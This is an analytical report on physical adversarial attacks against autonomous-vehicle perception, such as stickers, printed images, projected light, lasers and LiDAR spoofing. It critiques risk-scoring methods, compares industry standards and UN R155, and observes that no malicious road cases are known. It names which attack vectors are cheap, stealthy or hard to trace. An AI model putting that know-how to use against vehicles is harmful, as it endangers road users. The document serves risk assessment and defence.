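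In January 2026, a burglar stole clothes from a San Francisco yoga studio and rode away in a Waymo car. Police had not identified a suspect nearly six months later, according to Jacobs in *A thief used a Waymo as a getaway car*.

### The search for a malicious use of research attacks

Two web searches and two searches of research papers found no case of someone maliciously using an optimized pattern or a spoofed sensor signal against a self-driving car on a public road. The searches did not cover NHTSA's crash reports, the collision reports that companies file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles, or court records, any of which could contain a case.

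Such a case might appear in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) quotes a count of 1,366 distinct incidents in the database by March 2026. The relevant entries that the searches found describe research. *Incident 159* concerns Tencent's 2019 experiments on a Tesla, and the database has since downgraded it to an "issue", a category for potential rather than actual harm. Another entry reproduces IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017), an article about that year's stop-sign stickers. The searches did not check every incident in the database.

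The lack of a known case fits evidence that real adversaries mostly use simple methods. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023), a review of attacks on machine learning in general, cites this evidence and adds that security practitioners therefore give defenses against adversarial examples a low priority. But such attacks are also more likely to go unrecognized if few people look for them.

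### Telling an attack from a malfunction

Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems make some mistakes that closely resemble the effects of an attack, even when there is no attacker. In 2020, Tesla's Autopilot mistook a roadside Burger King logo for a stop sign and stopped the car (OECD, *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign*, 2020). Two years earlier, researchers had altered logos to cause this kind of error. An observer could not have told from the car's behavior alone whether the Burger King logo had been altered too.

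Failures can also affect many cars at once. On December 20, 2025, a power outage in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing (Torres, 2025). *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that the city's emergency responders had earlier counted at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and that the number later rose to 74. People could easily mistake an attack that stopped a few cars for another such failure.

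On July 4, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Francisco burned after driving over a firework, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). People were setting off fireworks across the city that night, so the fire need not have been an attack, but deliberately putting a firework in the car's path could have had the same result.

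Crash reports may not show whether an attack took place. California's reports describe the event and the surroundings in a standard format, according to *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). A sticker can appear in a report only if someone noticed it, and an infrared laser would leave no visible trace. An attack that makes a car brake without hitting anything may never lead to a collision report.

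Investigators would need the sensor recordings, where some LiDAR attacks leave a recognizable pattern. But *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) warns that investigators may need the manufacturer's help and special software to read a car's records, and that some data may be proprietary.

The recordings may also be deleted. When police sought video of the yoga-studio burglar in April 2026, three months after the theft, Waymo no longer had the footage from inside the car. It still had exterior footage, but with the faces blurred. Waymo has not disclosed how long it keeps video. If it deletes other sensor data on a similar schedule, the evidence of an attack could be gone before anyone suspects one.

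The cars' cameras are more useful against vandals, who have to come close, than against attackers who can work from a distance. In a 2025 test, researchers spoofed a moving car's LiDAR from 110 meters away. At that distance, the car's cameras might not show what the attacker was doing.

A company can detect a lasting attack more easily than a brief one because it can compare data from many cars. Suppose cars brake for no apparent reason on 1 in 10,000 passes through an intersection, and a sticker there raises the rate to 1 in 100. If its cars make 1,000 passes a day, the company would see about ten unexplained stops a day instead of one every ten days. A laser aimed at a single car would add only one stop, which would be very hard to distinguish from an ordinary error.

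The absence of known cases is therefore stronger evidence against frequent, conspicuous attacks than against rare, covert ones. If each attack had an independent 5% chance of becoming public, 20 attacks would have a 36% chance of all going unreported. The true chance is unknown, so the lack of reports does not put a reliable upper limit on the number of attacks.

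## Estimating which attacks are likely

No malicious cases of these attacks are known, so researchers can't estimate their likelihood by counting past cases. Chakraborty and Chen instead start from features of the attacks, such as how much they cost. They call their work the first quantitative risk assessment of physical attacks on autonomous vehicles. Other researchers have applied the car industry's standard to attacks on cameras, and their ratings for stickers and projectors are nearly the reverse of Chakraborty and Chen's.

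### The daily-life risk score

Chakraborty and Chen define daily-life risk as the likelihood that someone will use a given attack vector in real life. They list seven metrics that affect it, but their initial score uses only the three they consider most direct.

| Metric | What it measures | In the initial score? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Whether the attack is white-box, gray-box or black-box | No |
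| Effectiveness | How often the attack achieves its goal | No |
| Robustness | How well it works in different weather and lighting | No |
| Deployability | How easily someone can carry it out | Yes |
| Stealthiness | How hard the setup is to notice | Yes |
| Attacker's cost | The money needed to prepare and carry it out | Yes |
| Evaluation level | Whether researchers tested a component, a simulated car or a whole vehicle | No |

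The risk score of a vector $A$ with metrics $R_1,\dots,R_n$ is

$$\text{Risk}(A)=P(A\mid R_1,\dots,R_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(A\mid R_i)$$

where $P(A\mid R_i)$ is the likelihood that an attacker uses the vector, given its rating on one metric. Each factor is 1, 2/3 or 1/3. High deployability and high stealthiness score 1, while high cost scores 1/3 because it deters attackers.

| Attack vector | Deployability | Stealthiness | Cost | Risk score |
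|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D printed image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2D patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Coated camouflage sticker | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 3D object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Light projection | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Acoustic signal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

Camouflage, for example, scores 2/3 for deployability because covering a whole vehicle takes more work than attaching a patch. It scores 2/3 for stealthiness because a careful observer might notice the odd pattern, and 1 for cost because the materials are cheap. Multiplying the three scores gives 4/9, or 0.44.

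Lasers get the lowest value on every metric. Chakraborty and Chen estimate that one laser setup with a high attack success rate would cost about $10,000. It would also be hard to carry and visible to everyone on the street. They conclude that developers and policymakers should prioritize printed images, which anyone can make cheaply and disguise as roadside advertising.

### How much the ranking depends on the numbers

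Chakraborty and Chen say that the values are their subjective estimates and that finding the real ones would require a user study. They claim only that attackers are more likely to use a vector with a higher value.

Most of the ranking doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The printed image comes first because it does at least as well as every other vector on all three metrics. For the same reason, the patch ranks above camouflage, camouflage ranks above electromagnetic interference, and light, lasers and sound come last. The 3D object's place does depend on the numbers, because it is easier to deploy and harder to notice than camouflage but costs more. If a medium rating were worth 1/2 instead of 2/3, camouflage would score 0.25 and fall below the 3D object's 0.33.

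The ratings are more debatable than the numbers attached to them. The printed image gets the highest rating for stealthiness because it can pass for a roadside advertisement. But in the report's example of a poster that makes a car stop, the poster stands in front of the vehicle, where people would notice it.

The stealthiness metric also measures only how visible the setup is, not how much evidence the attack leaves behind. An attacker who fears arrest might prefer a laser to a patch because a laser leaves less evidence.

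The three metrics also overlap. Bulky equipment tends to be expensive, awkward to set up and easy to spot, so the formula can penalize a laser three times for one drawback. The $10,000 is mostly a one-time expense, so someone who used the equipment 100 times would pay about $100 per attack. The formula also gives a single score for all attackers, although even the full price would deter a well-funded group less than a teenager.

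### Why the score is not a probability

Chakraborty and Chen multiply the factors because they designed the metrics to affect an attacker's choice independently. But independence does not justify the formula. Suppose the metrics are independent of one another, both overall and among the cases in which someone uses the attack. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(A\mid R_1,\dots,R_n)=P(A)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(R_i\mid A)}{P(R_i)}=P(A)^{1-n}\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(A\mid R_i)$$

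Here $P(A)$ is the likelihood of the attack before considering any of the metrics. With three metrics, the product has to be divided by $P(A)^2$.

For example, suppose an attack starts with a 10% likelihood of use, and each of three favorable ratings would raise it to 20% on its own. Together they should raise it further, and Bayes' rule gives $0.2^3/0.1^2$, or 80%. The report's formula gives $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, so the three favorable ratings would make the attack far less likely.

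If $P(A)$ were the same for every vector, the formula would still rank them correctly. But $P(A)$ may differ between vectors, for instance because some kinds of attack are better known. A vector with a product of 0.02 and a $P(A)$ of 0.2 has a probability of 50%, which is lower than the 80% in the example above even though its product is higher.

If the factors were probabilities, a value of 1 for low cost would mean that low cost alone made an attack certain, whatever its other factors were. The patch, camouflage and the 3D object each have at least one factor of 1, so all three would have a final score of 1. The results make more sense as an index of how convenient each vector is.

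### Effectiveness and harm

An attacker presumably also cares whether the attack works. If effectiveness were a fourth factor, with hypothetical values of 1/3 for patches and 1 for 3D objects, the patch's score would fall to 0.22, below the 3D object's 0.33. The low value for patches is plausible, since most patch attacks that researchers tried on production cars failed. The high value for 3D objects has less support because most of the evidence comes from simulations and small lab tests.

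Chakraborty and Chen plan to add all four missing metrics. Adding attacker's knowledge would probably widen the gap between printed images and patches, since a plain poster requires no knowledge of the model. Evaluation level is an odd addition, because it describes how thoroughly researchers have tested an attack and may have little to do with whether anyone would use it. Adding metrics would also lower every score that is already below 1. A vector with medium ratings throughout scores 0.30 with three metrics and 0.06 with seven, so scores from the two versions would not be directly comparable.

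Even a perfect estimate of an attack's likelihood wouldn't measure the harm it does. A printed image of a pedestrian usually makes a car brake, while a laser that hides a real pedestrian could lead to a death. The printed image's score is 27 times the laser's. If the scores were proportional to likelihood, the laser would pose the greater overall danger if its average harm were more than 27 times as large. A policymaker who followed the ranking alone could therefore neglect rare but fatal attacks.

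### How the car industry rates attacks

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk throughout a vehicle's life. Its risk assessment covers both the impact of an attack and its feasibility. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that feasibility ranges from high for an attack that takes little effort to very low for one that takes very high effort.

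One of the standard's three ways to rate feasibility adds up points for five factors: the time the attack takes, the expertise it requires, the attacker's knowledge of the target, the window of opportunity and the equipment. The total is not a probability. *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry by the software vendor itemis, explains that attackers choose the path that takes the least effort rather than acting at random.

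Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who assess companies against the standard, note that it recommends methods but does not specify exactly how to determine the ratings. Two competent teams could therefore rate the same attack differently.

### Camera attacks under the standard

Kühr and colleagues used the standard to rate the camera attacks in their survey. They judged impact by the possible injuries and the loss of vehicle functions, and counted an attack as more serious if the attacker could control the result. For feasibility, they left out the time factor because they thought it would be misleading for attacks that exploit hardware characteristics, and they replaced the window of opportunity with the distance at which the original researchers tested the attack.

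They then gave impact $I$ and feasibility $F$ a value from 1 to 4 each and combined them into a risk level from 1 to 5. The formula in their paper has a misplaced bracket, but their published risk matrix matches

$$R=\max\left(1,\ \text{round}\left(\frac{5\,I\,F}{16}\right)\right)$$

The next table breaks down two of their ratings. More points mean an attack is harder. A total of up to 13 counts as high feasibility, 14 to 19 as medium, 20 to 24 as low, and 25 or more as very low.

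| Factor | Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign stickers | Projected images in *Phantom of the ADAS* |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Several experts, 8 points | One expert, 6 points |
| Knowledge | White-box, 11 points | Black-box, 0 points |
| Equipment | Standard, 0 points | Specialized, 4 points |
| Distance tested | Under 10 meters, 1 point | Under 100 meters, 0 points |
| Total | 20 points | 10 points |
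| Feasibility | Low (2) | High (4) |
| Impact | Major (3) | Severe (4) |
| Risk level | 2 | 5 |

Of the 38 attacks in their ratings table, 13 are high risk (level 4 or 5), 12 medium and 13 low. Ten of the 13 high-risk attacks use light, including camera blinding, several rolling-shutter attacks and all four level-5 attacks. The level-5 attacks are *Phantom of the ADAS*; *Optical Adversarial Attack* (2021), which uses a projector; *I Can See the Light* (2021), which uses infrared light; and a 2024 laser attack on traffic-light recognition. Of the other three high-risk attacks, one exploits interference patterns in photographs of screens, one fools an end-to-end driving model, and one alters images digitally.

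The low-risk group includes the stop-sign stickers, the printed patterns from *Seeing isn't Believing* and Athalye and colleagues' 3D-printed objects. According to Kühr and colleagues, such attacks rate low because they require white-box knowledge, expertise or specialized equipment, and in some cases because they have a short range. Two other printed-image attacks received medium ratings.

The next table compares the two sets of results, matching each attack to one of Chakraborty and Chen's vectors.

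| Attack | Vector | Daily-life risk score | Risk level for camera attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign stickers | 2D patch | 0.67 | 2 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 2D patch | 0.67 | 2 |
| *Phantom of the ADAS* | Light projection | 0.04 | 5 |
| *Rolling Colors* | Laser or infrared light | 0.04 | 4 |
| *Poltergeist* | Acoustic signal | 0.04 | 1 |

The methods give similar ratings to sound attacks, which Kühr and colleagues rate low partly because the original test worked only at very short range. Ratings for patches and light differ mainly because the methods include different factors. The daily-life score for a patch depends only on how easily someone can put it up, not on the knowledge needed to design it. The camera ratings give that knowledge heavy weight but leave out a projector's price and whether passers-by would notice it.

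The need for white-box knowledge of the model accounts for 11 of the stickers' 20 points. If the same stickers worked on a model the attacker knew nothing about, the total would drop to 9 and the risk level would rise from 2 to 4. The risk level therefore depends on how well patches transfer to unfamiliar models, and the evidence on that is mixed.

The two methods disagree partly because they were applied to different attacks. The printed images that Kühr and colleagues rated have computed patterns, whereas Chakraborty and Chen's top vector is an ordinary picture of a person or a car. A plain poster would need no expertise, inside knowledge or special equipment. If tested within 10 meters, it would score 1 point in total and have high feasibility, so it would count as an easy attack under both methods.

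Likewise, the category "laser or infrared light" covers attacks that differ greatly in difficulty. The $10,000 setup is expensive, but Kühr and colleagues found that two of the high-risk light attacks needed only standard equipment and minimal expertise. Rating individual attacks avoids this problem, but it takes more work, and the ratings go out of date as researchers improve the attacks.

The camera ratings also have weaknesses. They leave out the time factor, which can only make an attack look easier, because every factor adds points for difficulty. They use the distance at which an attack was tested, so an attack tested in a small room is penalized even if it would work from farther away. Multiplying impact by feasibility treats the steps between levels as equal, but the evidence doesn't show that a severe impact is exactly twice as bad as a moderate one.

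### Plans for the standard

The 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is current but under review, according to BSI's catalog entry for the standard, *Road vehicles. Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). Krzeszewski (2025) co-leads the joint group responsible for the standard. In his December 2025 presentation, *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, he expected work on the second edition to start in 2026 and take more than three years.

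The group has decided to keep the same scope and structure but plans to add guidance and examples, including some for companies that know only part of the design of the vehicle their part will go into. That could reduce the differences between assessors' ratings, but Krzeszewski's list of major changes includes nothing about attacks on perception. A new edition of the companion guide, ISO's *Road vehicles — Guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering*, was in its approval phase in mid-2026. It covers how to audit a company's security management, so it would not settle how to rate the likelihood of a sticker attack.

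### The UN regulation's threat list

A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is binding in the countries that apply it. Authorities there must refuse to approve a new vehicle type if the manufacturer has not carried out an "exhaustive risk assessment". The regulation defines risk as the potential for a threat to exploit a vehicle's vulnerabilities and cause harm. This definition is broader than daily-life risk because it includes the harm.

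The regulation has a list of threats that every manufacturer must consider. Most involve hacking, such as malware or a corrupted software update. None of the entries names an altered road sign, an adversarial patch or a projected image. Three come close:

- Spoofed messages, such as false satellite-positioning signals or false messages from other vehicles
- Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors
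- Manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for which the example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor

A laser aimed at a LiDAR fits the entry on sensor interference reasonably well. A sticker is harder to classify, because it does not interfere with the camera itself. However, manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so they cannot ignore stickers just because the list omits them.

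The listed countermeasures are of limited use against physical attacks. A car can check the digital signature on a message from another vehicle, but an ordinary stop sign has none. UNECE also suggests comparing data from different sources, which could help against false objects, but it lists this measure for threats such as falsified mileage, not for sensor interference. If a listed measure is irrelevant or insufficient, the manufacturer must find another one.

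The text of UN R155 that includes Supplements 2 and 3 still does not mention altered signs. Supplement 2, adopted in June 2023, was meant to improve the explanations and examples of spoofing, according to *UN R155* (2023) from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. Supplement 3 took effect on January 10, 2025. A May 2026 proposal listed on the same site concerns ordinary equipment that draws power from the vehicle and does not address perception, though other proposals may.

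### What the recorded incidents imply

The incidents on public roads provide a rough test of these methods. On Chakraborty and Chen's scale, the traffic cones that activists used to stop robotaxis would score 1 for deployability, 1 for cost, and 1/3 for stealthiness, because people place them in full view. Their overall score would be 0.33, the same as a 3D object's and a third of the printed image's. But the cone is the only one of the three that people are known to have used outside research.

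This suggests that low cost and ease matter, but that stealthiness may matter less than the score implies, since protesters often want people to see what they have done. Someone trying to cause a crash without being caught would have different priorities, and the known incidents provide little evidence about such a person. They also can't show whether the eight vectors are in the right order, because none of the incidents involved any of those vectors.

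The feasibility method handles the cone better. Under the camera-attack point system, a cone would get 10 points, all because the attacker has to be within arm's reach of the car, so its feasibility would be high. It also immobilizes the car, which counts as a severe loss of function even when nobody is hurt, so the cone would reach level 5. But the attack in *Phantom of the ADAS* is also at level 5, and it has no known malicious use. High feasibility doesn't show that anyone has a reason to carry out an attack.

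The incidents also fit itemis' point that attackers choose the easiest path. Someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi doesn't need an adversarial patch if a cone works. The likelihood of an attack therefore depends on the other ways to achieve the same goal, but the daily-life score rates each vector separately. A better estimate would start with the attacker's goal and compare all the ways to reach it, including crude ones that don't involve machine learning.

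A UNECE regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles for attacks, keep data that investigators can analyze, and report to the authorities at least once a year. If those reports included suspected attacks on perception, regulators could begin to replace subjective scores with observed rates. But the regulation does not apply in the United States, where nearly all the known incidents took place.
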